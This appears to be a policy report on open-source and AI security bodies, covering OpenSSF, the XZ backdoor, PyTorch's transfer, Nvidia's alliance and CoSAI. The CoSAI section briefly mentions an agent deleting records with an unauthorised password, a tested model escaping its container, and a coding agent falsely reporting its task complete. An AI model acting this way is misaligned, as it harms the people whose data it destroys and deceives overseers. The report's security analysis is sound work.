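Most of the streams that lasted could build on projects that existed before May 2022. Scorecard dated from 2020, Sigstore from 2021, and Alpha-Omega from February 2022. The plan may have brought them attention and money, but they might have grown without it.

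### Alpha-Omega, Sigstore, SLSA and Scorecard

Alpha-Omega began with $5 million from Google and Microsoft. Its "Alpha" side gives grants to the most important projects, while "Omega" was meant to scan at least 10,000 others for flaws. AWS says the grants pay for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools. This help matters because many community projects, including the widely used Node.js, lacked "the time, people and expertise for security", according to Alpha-Omega's *Grantee Outcomes By Investment 2023* (2024).

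Alpha-Omega made just over $2 million in grants in 2022. In 2023 it gave more than $2.8 million to eight organisations, an average of about $350,000 each. By then it was a directed fund with three contributors (AWS, Google and Microsoft), a structure it chose partly to keep decisions quick. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million.

That four-year total is less than a third of what the Mobilization Plan sought for its first year alone. But over two years, work that Alpha-Omega funded with OSTIF fixed more than 100 problems in eight projects, including 11 of critical or high severity. One of the eight was OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic.

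Sigstore lets developers sign their software so that users can check who released it and whether anyone has altered it. Its public log held over 32 million entries from more than 17,000 projects by August 2023. The number of separate identities using Sigstore each month rose from 5–6 million in January 2025 to 14–15 million in September, according to OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). An identity can be an automated build system rather than a person. Nvidia and Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, use Sigstore to sign AI models.

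The original goal was for 50 of the 200 most important projects, and 1,000 of the top 10,000, to sign their releases in compatible ways. The growth in identities, though impressive, does not show whether those projects took part.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) sets requirements for recording how a program was built and from what source. OpenSSF released version 1.0 in April 2023, and npm adopted it to check packages. In March 2026 SLSA reached "Graduated" status, the top stage for an OpenSSF project, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026).

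Scorecard rates a project's security practices. In 2022 more than 1,600 code repositories used it themselves, and by August 2023 OpenSSF was scanning over a million projects with it every week. Behlendorf suggested that a better measure of success was whether the average score rose over a year. But a higher average would show only that projects had adopted better practices. OpenSSF would need data on attacks to show that they had become rarer or less harmful.

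The evidence on attacks is discouraging. In 2025 attackers took over maintainers' accounts and put malicious code into packages with billions of weekly downloads. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, told Cybersecurity Dive that vulnerable versions still made up 13% of all Log4j downloads, nearly four years after the fix. OpenSSF cannot make companies install the safer versions it helps developers publish.

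### XZ Utils

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Someone had hidden a backdoor in it that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines.

The culprit, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed useful work for more than two years. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that the project's unpaid maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control, which he eventually did. Jia Tan then published two releases containing the backdoor, which had reached mostly test versions of Linux when Freund found it.

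Sigstore would not have stopped this attack. A signature shows who released a program, and Jia Tan was entitled to release XZ Utils. SLSA might have made the attack harder, because the published files included a build script that was missing from the public repository. A trustworthy record of an automated build from that repository would have exposed the difference. But Jia Tan had hidden other parts of the backdoor in the repository's test files, and could perhaps have put the script there too.

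The best protection against the XZ attack would have been a second trustworthy maintainer, or pay for the existing one. Alpha-Omega's grants can provide such help, but only after someone notices that an important project depends on one exhausted volunteer. The Mobilization Plan had included a stream to identify critical software. More than a year after the attack, Nalley said that projects run by one or two volunteers still needed investment.

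The response to the XZ attack went better than the effort to prevent it. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, said the agency had done a lot to help people reach one another during incidents, and that this helped in the XZ crisis. That coordination may not last, though, because Cable and Black have both left CISA, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that staff cuts had essentially ended the agency's open-source work. CISA's spokeswoman said the agency remained "laser-focused" on the subject.

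### AI developers as funders

In March 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave $12.5 million in grants, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage. AWS said it contributed $2.5 million. The money is mainly for helping maintainers deal with a flood of security reports, many from automated systems, according to the Linux Foundation's *Linux Foundation Announces $12.5 Million in Grant Funding from Leading Organizations* (2026).

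AI companies helped cause this problem. Their models can search code for flaws much faster than volunteers can check the results, and a false report may take an expert as long to investigate as a real one. Black described the developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, as "underwater" from reviewing worthless AI-written patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project welcomed OpenSSF's help but warned that grants alone would not solve the problem.

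It is reasonable for companies that sell these models to help pay for checking the models' output, and they need the software to be secure because their own products run on it. But $12.5 million is less than a fifth of the Mobilization Plan's first-year budget. Techzine's *Linux Foundation receives $12.5 million for open source security* noted that the announcement gave few practical details.

The grants will help most if they increase the number of flaws that maintainers fix. Eric Brewer of Google observed in 2022 that the industry was fairly good at finding flaws but struggled to fix them. Better AI tools for finding flaws would worsen this imbalance unless they also produced patches that maintainers could trust.

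### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies could copy parts of the response to Log4Shell. Like Log4j, some of the software their products depend on is a public good, because everyone benefits when someone makes it safer, including competitors who paid nothing. Pooled money suits this work well. A fund like Alpha-Omega could pay for an audit of the Model Context Protocol's code or a public tool for testing agents, and OpenSSF already has experience managing such projects.

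A visible security incident can also persuade companies to act. Log4Shell gave thousands of companies the same urgent problem. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 directly harmed far fewer, so the others had less immediate reason to pay. A government can still bring competitors together, as the White House did in 2022, but what happened to the pledges suggests that it should ask for signed commitments with payment dates.

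The comparison is much weaker when the danger comes from a frontier model itself. Anyone could read Log4j's code, test a repair and suggest a better one. This openness helped almost immediately, when people found that the first fix was incomplete and the volunteers released another within days. OpenSSF argued in 2022 that open-source software allows direct repairs that private software does not. Most leading AI models are private, so outsiders can report a problem but must rely on the developer to fix it and to give them enough access to check the result.

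Fixing an AI model may also be less certain than fixing Log4j, whose maintainers could disable the dangerous feature. If a model sometimes breaks into other companies' systems to complete a task, its developer may not find any single part to remove. Further training might stop the behaviour in every test but not in situations that nobody tested.

A developer that runs a private model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, or switch it off, so old versions need not stay in use for years. With openly released models, people can keep using an old copy, just as some companies still download flawed versions of Log4j.

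An emergency team like the one OpenSSF proposed would be harder to create for AI. A Java expert from any company could have helped repair Log4j, but the people who best understand a private model mostly work for its developer, and a competitor's experts would need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Before an emergency, AI companies would have to agree on who could have that access, what they could see and what they could tell their own employers.

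## What changes when a company hands a project to a neutral host

OpenSSF has always been part of the Linux Foundation, so its record cannot show how the same work would have gone without a host. Projects that began inside a company and later moved to a host allow a better comparison. PyTorch, which Meta handed to the Linux Foundation in 2022, has years of data from before the move and a year from after it. The Open Secure AI Alliance is much more relevant to AI security, but Nvidia ran it for only five weeks before handing it over.

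### PyTorch before and after

Meta released PyTorch, its toolkit for building AI models, in 2017. The licence let anyone use and change the software, but Meta decided its direction. By PyTorch's own account, the project's business side ran "like a scrappy startup" for a long time after the release. In September 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation. According to the Linux Foundation, the members of its first governing board came from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia.

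The licence stayed the same, so Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, could study a change in who controlled the software while access to it stayed constant. They collected the code changes that 4,138 people made between April 2020 and September 2023, and identified those people's employers from email addresses and online profiles. Meta's employees were about a third of the contributors and made over 70% of the changes.

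Yue and Nagle expected outside companies to react differently depending on what they stood to lose. A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on its chips. If Meta later dropped support for those chips, the work would be wasted. Economists call this risk a hold-up problem, and it discourages companies from investing. A company that only builds an app with PyTorch runs less risk, because it can keep using the software whatever Meta decides.

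To separate the effect of the move from general trends, they compared companies' employees with contributors who had no known company, such as those using personal or university email addresses. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because a few companies probably knew of the plan by then. The table gives the average chance that a contributor changed code in a given month, calculated from their regression estimates.

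| Contributors | Before | Transition | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| All outside companies | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| Chip makers | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Cloud and app companies | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| No known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The chip makers' rate doubled, while the rate for cloud and app companies barely changed. Yue and Nagle put the chip makers' rise at 47%, mainly because they divided by the later rate instead of the earlier one. Google counts as a chip maker here because almost all its changes helped PyTorch run on Google's own chips. The increase for outside companies as a whole in the year after the move is not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

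Meta's employees became more active during the transition, then their activity fell sharply. Whether they ended up less active than before depends on the month in which the comparison begins. Overall, PyTorch gained very little activity from the move. Yue and Nagle think this is because a founder who gives up control has less reason to keep investing, which offsets some of what outsiders add.

The increase in chip makers' contributions came from companies that were not on the first board. Nvidia, which was on it, contributed less than before, so having a board seat does not explain the increase. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia had little to fear from Meta anyway, since its chips were too popular for PyTorch to drop. The other chip makers seem to have cared more that Meta could no longer decide alone than about having a vote themselves.

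### What the PyTorch study can and cannot show

OpenAI released ChatGPT soon after the move, and the excitement that followed might have drawn chip makers to PyTorch under any owner. Yue and Nagle tested this with TensorFlow, a similar toolkit that Google controlled throughout. If ChatGPT were the cause, chip makers should have pulled ahead of other companies there too, but they did not.

Chip makers don't seem to have been just filling in for departing Meta engineers. If they had been, outside companies would have done more in the areas of PyTorch where Meta cut back. Yue and Nagle divided the project into 158 areas and found that outside companies tended to do less in those areas.

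These checks make it fairly likely that the move caused the chip makers' increase. But the study covers one project that moved once, and the move affected everyone working on it at the same time, so no comparison group was completely unaffected. The study also provides little evidence about why Meta's own contributions changed, since Meta chose when to leave. It counts code changes, which don't show whether PyTorch became more secure.

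The result also does not show how much the Linux Foundation itself contributed, because Meta gave up sole control, created a board of large companies and brought in a well-known host all at the same time. A new independent nonprofit with the same board might have reassured chip makers just as well.

Meta's employees also kept much of the practical control. As of July 2024, only they could give final approval to a change, because Meta ran its own products on PyTorch's latest code. The chip makers may therefore have been responding more to the promise of shared control than to any change in who approved their work.

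The Linux Foundation helps fund Nagle's research lab, though he and Yue say it had no role in the study. They found that the move produced little extra work overall, a result a sponsor would not have wanted.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance under Nvidia

Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July 2026 with nearly 40 partners, but without Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that the stated aim was an "open defense stack for agents". "Stack" here means all the layers of software around an AI agent, including those that check its identity, limit what it may do and shut it down.

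Nvidia seems to have had several motives. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened earlier that month. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that came close to the best private ones, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. Governments were also discussing new rules for such models. Mark Weatherford of Nvidia told Tech.eu that the company wanted to "get in front of this conversation".

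Much of what the partners brought to the alliance already existed. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists HPE's work on SPIFFE/SPIRE, which verifies the identity of agents and other services, and Safetensors, Hugging Face's safe format for storing model weights. Hugging Face had offered Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, so it did not need the alliance to find the format a neutral host.

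The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, criticised the new group for having no charter. The nonprofit had its own interest in the matter, because it runs AI security work that competes for the same companies' time. But the criticism was reasonable. With a charter, a company thinking of joining could have seen who set the new group's priorities and whether Nvidia could overrule everyone else.

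In early August, the Open Secure AI Alliance reported more than 120 members. That week, at the Black Hat security conference, it presented new tools for securing agents and its proposal for a confidential exchange of incident findings, according to Kerravala (2026) in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*.

The Linux Foundation joined the alliance as an inaugural partner in July. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* says the foundation worked on the exchange proposal with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other members. The foundation's own announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, invited anyone to comment on the draft or submit changes, so the alliance's main project was open to outsiders before the alliance had a host.

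### What the move produced

The Linux Foundation took over on 2 September. In a press release on 14 September, it described the purpose as building "a Shared, Open Defense Stack for the AI Era" (Linux Foundation, 2026), which is close to what Nvidia had promised in July.

The clearest change is that companies now apply through the Linux Foundation's enrolment system, and the foundation's staff vet them. Weatherford said that there were some companies and organisations "you may not want to be part of this", but did not say how the foundation identifies them. Nvidia no longer controls admissions, at least formally, which matters because a founder with that control could keep its competitors out.

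Much less is public about how the alliance governs itself. When the move took effect, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website had no charter, budget, voting rules or names of board members, and no information on which of the Linux Foundation's legal forms the alliance would use. Tech.eu's October report had none of these details either. Members may have seen more than the public, because the Linux Foundation normally attaches a fund's charter to the agreement that companies sign. It is unclear whether the alliance had adopted a charter or elected a board by December.

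The membership figures do not yet show that the move attracted companies, because October's count of more than 100 is not clearly higher than August's. But the two counts may use different definitions, and the total may rise quickly once the foundation vets the remaining applicants.

GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, joined after the move. In *Building AI security in the open* (2026), it said that AI security is strongest when many defenders can inspect and test it, and that customers should be able to choose between private and open-weight models. GitLab did not mention the Linux Foundation or neutral governance, and it might have joined an alliance run by Nvidia for the same reasons.

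There is also little sign that priorities have changed. The exchange and the open defence stack both date from before the move. An Nvidia executive was still defending the alliance to journalists in October, at a conference in Prague, and Nvidia released Model Risk Bench in December. This is partly good news, because PyTorch's experience suggests that a founder may lose interest after giving up control, and Nvidia evidently had not. But it also suggests that Nvidia still did much of the work, which usually gives a company a large say in what gets done.

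### Nvidia, Hugging Face and the case for open models

The Linux Foundation said the alliance would work under its "neutral governance". On 3 September, one day after the move, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026).

The purchase makes it harder for the alliance to be neutral. Two of the five companies Nvidia named as contributors to the exchange proposal would belong to the same group. Many developers download open models from Hugging Face, so the alliance's founder would own one of the main sources of the models the alliance wants to secure. Hugging Face was also the victim of the July break-in. In a similar future incident, Nvidia could own the victim, supply chips to the company responsible and belong to the body reviewing the evidence.

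A charter could deal with some of this by giving companies under common ownership a single board representative, as OSERA does, and by barring members from reviews that involve their own subsidiaries. Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the alliance has done either.

The alliance also takes a side on whether developers should release their models' weights. Its website calls open models and weights "foundational to secure AI". The alliance cites the advantages for defenders and also argues that when many companies can build on capable models, "rivalry extends beyond model developers to chips, applications, and services". That may well be true, but Nvidia sells chips and would benefit if more companies ran their own models.

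The host agrees with the founder about this. On launch day, the Linux Foundation published *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, which argues that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its harness, the software that lets a model observe its surroundings and act. It adds that several smaller models in a good harness have often outperformed a larger frontier model. This is a good argument for publishing harnesses, but a weaker one for releasing the weights of the most capable models.

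Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company stayed out of the alliance because he worried people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and he called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models, according to The Stack. Moving the alliance to the Linux Foundation does not address this objection. Anthropic has no general objection to the Linux Foundation as a host, since it gave the Model Context Protocol to another of the foundation's bodies. The Linux Foundation can treat Nvidia and its competitors equally and still leave out a company that disagrees with the alliance's purpose.

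### Which effects have evidence

| Possible effect of moving to a host | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Companies whose products depend on the project contribute more | Measured for PyTorch's chip makers |
| The founder contributes less | Measured for PyTorch, but the result depends on the dates chosen |
| Total work on the project grows | Measured for PyTorch; the gain was very small |
| Members share running costs | Plausible; the PyTorch Foundation says it could not sustain its automated testing without members' hardware and engineers |
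| The project survives if the founder loses interest | Plausible, because the host keeps the name and the money |
| The founder stops controlling who may join | Plausible for the alliance; Nvidia says the Linux Foundation now vets applicants |
| The founder stops controlling priorities | Only claimed for the alliance |
| Security work speeds up | Only claimed for the alliance |

The PyTorch result probably applies to some of the alliance's work but not to the exchange. A security company that built its product around Nvidia's agent software would face the same hold-up problem that chip makers once faced with Meta, and a neutral host could reassure it. A company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident worries instead that competitors will learn its secrets. It would need to know who can read the report, and the Linux Foundation's ownership of the alliance's name does not determine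 who can.

Researchers could eventually repeat Yue and Nagle's count on the alliance's public code. With only five weeks of data from before the move, they could not make the same comparison, but they could see whether Nvidia's competitors contribute and whether Nvidia's share falls.

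## What CoSAI covers and what it has produced

CoSAI has been publishing security guidance since 2025, while Nvidia's alliance is too new to have much of a record. Most of CoSAI's guidance is about protecting models from tampering and limiting what AI agents can do. It has published much less on the harm people can do with a model they are allowed to use, because its charter mostly excludes that subject. There is little public evidence of how many companies follow its advice.

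### The charter's scope

The binding part of the charter covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely, with the goal of reducing security risks "specific to AI systems". CoSAI gives these examples of attacks:

- stealing a model;
- poisoning its training data;
- giving it malicious instructions through prompt injection;
- working out whether a particular record was in its training data;
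- reconstructing private information from the model or from the updates computed during training;
- extracting confidential information from the training data.

The charter excludes misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, malware generation, phishing content and anything else "in the domain of content safety". An appendix to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also lists ethics, explainability, consumer privacy, deepfakes and "safety" itself as exclusions. The appendix does not amend the charter, but it suggests that CoSAI reads the exclusions broadly.

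"Scaled abuse prevention", an item in the charter's list of risks, doesn't fit this division between attacks on a model and harmful uses of it. It is a defence, and the charter doesn't define it. It might mean stopping criminals from opening thousands of chatbot accounts to write scam emails, but phishing content is out of scope. CoSAI also plans to recommend ways to prevent abuse of public language models, so it evidently expects to do some work on misuse.

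The table applies the charter to some of the main frontier AI risks.

| Risk | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Yes | The charter lists model theft |
| An attacker takes over an agent | Yes | The charter lists prompt injection |
| Criminals use AI to attack ordinary networks | Yes, for advice to defenders | One founding workstream has this task |
| A model writes malware for a customer | No | The charter excludes it |
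| A model helps a customer make a biological weapon | Probably not | It resembles the excluded content safety topics |
| An agent exceeds its authority without an attacker | Unclear | It involves both secure operation and the model's own behaviour |

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up a database, and the agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to delete customer records. The problem is in CoSAI's scope because the company operated the agent insecurely, with the password where the agent could find it. But the agent also used a password nobody had given it, which many researchers would call a safety problem.

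CoSAI has taken up the first half of this problem without changing its charter. In August 2026 it published a post on isolating agents, which opened with an Anthropic researcher who learned from an unexpected email that the model he was testing had broken out of its container. A month later the defenders workstream released *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, which treats the AI system as a possible insider threat. "Zero trust" is an established approach in which a network checks every request instead of trusting whoever is already inside. For an agent, this means software separate from the model controls whether the agent may delete a file, regardless of the model's output.

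Such controls could limit the damage from a badly behaved agent, but they do not help developers understand why the model misbehaved or how to train it differently. They also depend on someone setting the right permissions. When CoSAI released its paper on agents' identities, Ian Molloy of IBM, who helps lead a workstream, said that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful".

### What the workstreams have published

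Under the charter, each of the three founding workstreams was to produce a survey paper by the end of 2024. The board approved the first, CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), in June 2025. The defenders' paper followed in July, and publication sped up after that.

| Workstream | Main outputs to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | Risks and controls paper (June 2025); model signing paper (September 2025); Artifact Integrity Maturity Model (October 2026) |
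| Defenders | *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (July 2025); *AI Incident Response Framework* (autumn 2025); *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (September 2026) |
| Risk governance | Risk Map; Project CodeGuard (February 2026); *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (May 2026) |
| Agents | *Model Context Protocol Security* (January 2026, second version in September); *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (April 2026) |

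The defenders workstream was chartered to prepare security teams for AI-assisted attacks, but its three main papers are mostly about protecting AI systems. The incident response framework, for example, has playbooks for data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). The framework would help a bank that runs a chatbot much more than a hospital that uses no AI but faces attackers who do, although the hospital's problem is closer to what the charter described.

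The Risk Map is a framework for identifying, analysing and reducing security risks in AI systems. The shared responsibility framework is for when something has gone wrong and the model's developer, the cloud company and the customer may all blame one another.

The Technical Steering Committee first set out three principles for agents in July 2025. People should govern an agent and remain accountable for it. The agent should have only the permissions its purpose requires, and should fail predictably. Its operators should record its activity and monitor it in real time. These principles are sensible but too general for an engineer to build from.

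CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) sorts almost 40 threats to systems that use MCP into 12 categories and separates old security problems that AI makes worse from new ones. After CoSAI presented the paper at a conference, most of the questions were about delegation. If a user's agent delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third, the third needs a way to check what the user allowed. The paper's second version is meant to give companies something they can audit their systems against.

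Some of the planned work most relevant to frontier AI has not appeared. CoSAI listed its recent research in July 2026 and announced several more papers that autumn, but none of this work was about responsible scaling policies or the abuse of public language models.

### How the model signing guidance works

A model usually consists of many files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. If a developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an outdated tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. CoSAI therefore recommends one signature for the whole collection:

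1. The developer's software calculates a separate fingerprint, or hash, for each file. It can split very large files into portions and process them in parallel.
2. The software puts the hashes into a single list, called a manifest, and the developer signs it.
3. The developer publishes the signature separately from the model, so the same method works for any file format.
4. The customer checks that the signature belongs to a developer it trusts, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. If one differs, the customer rejects the model.

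CoSAI advises customers to check a model for tampering after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it, since someone could alter it in between. If everyone does this, a website that distributes models can't secretly change them.

The signed statement can also include claims about the model, such as which data the developer used for training or how the model scored on a test. The signature proves who made the claim, but not that it is true. CoSAI answers that customers can stop trusting a developer who lies, but they would first have to discover the lie, and few can inspect a model's training data. It would help more if independent testers signed their own results, which CoSAI's approach allows.

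CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a company signs finished models. At the second, it links each signature to those of the models and other components it built on, so that customers can trace a model's history. At the third, it attaches detailed records that software can check, for example to reject any model trained on a forbidden dataset.

The method is sound, but it solves a fairly narrow problem. If an attacker poisoned the training data before the developer signed the model, the signature would still be valid. Signing doesn't prevent theft, because a thief can run the weights without the signature. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it claims that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", which is wrong. A signature might even help a plaintiff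 prove that the developer released the faulty model.

### How Project CodeGuard works

Cisco built Project CodeGuard to deal with security flaws in code written by its own programmers' AI agents. An agent might, for instance, leave a password in a program or omit the check on who is making a request. Cisco released the project publicly in October 2025 and donated it to CoSAI four months later.

Santos (2026), in *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI*, explains that CodeGuard's rules work as "persistent prompts", which a coding agent reads along with the programmer's request. Some rules always apply, such as those against putting passwords in code and using outdated encryption, while others apply only to certain files or projects. CodeGuard also has "skills", packages of more detailed guidance that an agent loads when it needs them. Software converts the rules into the formats that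 different coding products use, so a company can change products without rewriting the rules.

Without the rule, an agent asked to build a login page might write the database password directly into the code. The rule prohibits this, but nothing forces the agent to comply, because the model that might make the mistake is also the one applying the rule. A company would still need separate software to scan the finished code and block anything unsafe.

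Research on similar methods is somewhat encouraging. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, found that interventions can change the code models write, and that stronger systems sometimes produce working, secure code in benchmark tests. But instructions may have side effects. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a different one-page rules file on four coding agents. With the rules in place, one agent reported its task complete even though its code failed most of the hidden tests.

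No one seems to have independently tested CodeGuard itself. Cisco says it has used the project internally "with great success" but gives no figures. A fairly cheap experiment could show whether the rules help. CoSAI could give the same agents the same tasks with and without the rules, then count the security flaws and check whether the programs still work.

CoSAI accepted the donated project even though passwords left in code are hardly a risk "specific to AI systems", since programmers were leaving them there long before AI agents existed. CoSAI's sponsors cannot vote to widen its scope, but they evidently have some room to interpret it when they favor a proposal.

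### Evidence of use

CoSAI's repositories had attracted only modest interest by late July 2026. The six featured on its GitHub page had between 34 and 120 stars each, which users give to bookmark a repository. The agents workstream had the most stars. The risk governance workstream had the fewest, and users had made only five forks, or copies, of it. CodeGuard had 239 stars, and a public registry recorded 238 installations of CoSAI's *software-security* (2026), the skill that contains CodeGuard's rules.

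These figures probably understate readership and use, since people can read a guide without starring it and companies can copy CodeGuard without using the registry. They are still low for a coalition that includes Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The best example of adoption in CoSAI's signing paper is Nvidia, which has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. But Nvidia started six months before CoSAI approved the paper, and it uses a format that it helped develop at OpenSSF, which released the format in June (OpenSSF, 2025). Nvidia's signatures are good evidence that the format works at scale, but not that CoSAI's guidance persuaded anyone to use it.

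There is little evidence that CoSAI has had influence outside the coalition. *Collaborative penetration testing suite for emerging generative AI algorithms* (2025) presents its testing tools as supporting CoSAI's goals, but this does not mean that it tested CoSAI's advice. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (Molloy and Wampler, 2025), published by the AI Alliance, summarises the MCP security paper, but it is not an independent review because Molloy helped lead the work it summarises.

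By July 2026, OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance had joined CoSAI's Technical Steering Committee. CoSAI described this as recognition that its work was "at the forefront". Their joining is a better sign of recognition than a press release, because all three have their own work to promote, but it doesn't show that they use CoSAI's guidance.

CoSAI's host, OASIS, requires Statements of Use for an OASIS Standard. CoSAI's guides do not go through that process, so no company has had to confirm that it used one successfully. CoSAI could get better evidence by asking for these statements, along with an account of what went wrong.

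### Overlap and the MOSAIC group

CoSAI's sponsors also publish competing guidance. In December 2025, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) described a "fragmented landscape" and proposed another framework to address it. The framework covers security as well as harmful content, which CoSAI excludes. That gave Cisco a reason to publish it separately, but customers now have another document to read.

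CoSAI overlaps more with the Open Secure AI Alliance. When Nvidia launched the alliance, the group's plans included agent identity, isolation, safe model formats and secure coding, according to Infosecurity Magazine. CoSAI already had work on all of these except perhaps model formats. Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco belong to both groups and could divide the work sensibly, with CoSAI writing the guidance and the alliance building the tools. OpenSSF and CoSAI have done roughly this with model signing.

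CoSAI's guidance has not yet met the demand for it. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society still put incident response playbooks, risk management for agents and AI security standards among the ten most cost-effective priorities, months after CoSAI had published papers on the first two. The leaders may have known about those papers and wanted something better, or they may not have known about them.

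MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), a group that CoSAI joined in April 2026, aims to reduce this confusion without creating another host. It grew out of a one-day forum that OWASP's AI Exchange organised with the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. The other founding participants were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. NIST's involvement gives CoSAI a link to the US government, but not an official endorsement of its papers.

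The participants plan to share their schedules and upcoming publications, which could stop two groups from unknowingly writing the same guide. OWASP's AI Exchange has also contributed a taxonomy that links equivalent terms and security measures in different frameworks. A company that already follows OWASP's advice on prompt injection could use the taxonomy to find the matching parts of other guidance.

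The case for the group is reasonable, though its announcement overstates the evidence. The announcement cites a SANS survey in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills, and presents these breaches as one of the harms of fragmented guidance (GlobeNewswire, 2026). But teams can lack skills for many other reasons, such as a shortage of staff or training.

MOSAIC deliberately has little formal structure. It works through GitHub under OWASP's principles of openness, fairness and integrity, and any mature AI security initiative may join. This let the founders reach an agreement to cooperate in an afternoon. But the announced plan gives MOSAIC no power to make a member withdraw a duplicate guide or adopt a common definition. If CoSAI and OWASP disagreed about whether an agent exceeding its authority was a security problem or a safety problem, MOSAIC could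 record both answers, but each group would still decide what to publish.

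## Public records and confidential security information

CoSAI drafts its guides in public, which does little harm because a draft on signing models is not much use to an attacker. But anyone who reads a report of an unfixed flaw may be able to exploit it, so open-source developers have kept such reports private for years. In 2026 the Linux Foundation and its members set out to extend this practice through Akrites, which deals with flaws that AI models find in ordinary software, and the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential incident exchange that the Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed.

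### What the hosts' rules say about secrets

OASIS has the strictest rules on where a project may work. Section 9.1 of its Open Project Rules requires a project to keep all contributions, comments, decisions and records of discussions on publicly visible tools that OASIS has designated or authorised. A project may not hold technical discussions or store documents anywhere else. Under Section 9.2, OASIS promises never to inhibit free access to material in a project's repositories, and no one, including the maintainers, may delete it.

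Suppose an engineer at a bank reports a faulty agent to CoSAI and accidentally attaches a log that reveals a way into the bank's systems. CoSAI's maintainers could mark the log as superseded, but the original would have to stay available in the repository's history. OASIS does not have to keep material that the law requires it to remove. That exception might cover customers' personal data in the log, but probably not the information about how to get into the bank's systems.

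The rules also make it awkward for CoSAI to receive private reports about flaws in its own tools, because Section 9.1 has no exception for them. OASIS staff may well allow such reports in practice. Meetings are slightly less restricted because the public notes need to cover only outcomes. Members could describe a flaw aloud and record only that they had agreed to fix it.

The Linux Foundation's restriction is much narrower. Its antitrust policy bars confidential information from the standards that its working groups write. Members also may not contribute such information while drafting a standard, unless another Linux Foundation policy permits it. If a standard included one company's trade secret, everyone else would need that company's permission to follow it. The clause does not stop a software project from keeping an unfixed flaw private.

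The AI Alliance has the broadest ban on confidential information, which it justifies on the grounds that secrecy conflicts with open innovation and that avoiding it helps members comply with antitrust law.

### The legal value of publication

The antitrust argument for public records is that competitors find it harder to collude where customers and regulators can read what they write. If engineers from Google and Microsoft discuss a specification on an archived mailing list, either company can later use the archive to show what they said.

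But competitors can collude in public. In the early 1990s the US Justice Department accused several airlines of negotiating prices through a shared system for publishing fares. The department alleged that an airline would announce a future fare increase, see whether its competitors matched it, and withdraw it if they did not. The airlines settled the case. AI developers who posted their planned release dates in a public repository could face a similar accusation.

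Publication also simplifies compliance with export controls. The US Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods, and explaining controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States. Under Section 734.7, unclassified technology and software generally fall outside the regulations once they are available to the public without restrictions on sharing them further. Posting them on an open website is enough in most cases, although some encryption software has extra conditions. This is why Huawei can read CoSAI's public drafts despite the limits on what American companies may send it.

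A private list does not get this benefit, but the regulations exempt vulnerability disclosure from their special controls on technology for intrusion software, meaning programs built to get past a computer's defences. A researcher can therefore usually send details of a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. The exemption does not lift the separate restrictions on companies such as Huawei. It is also unclear how far it would cover a report on how an AI model escaped from a test environment, since the report might contain technical details of the model.

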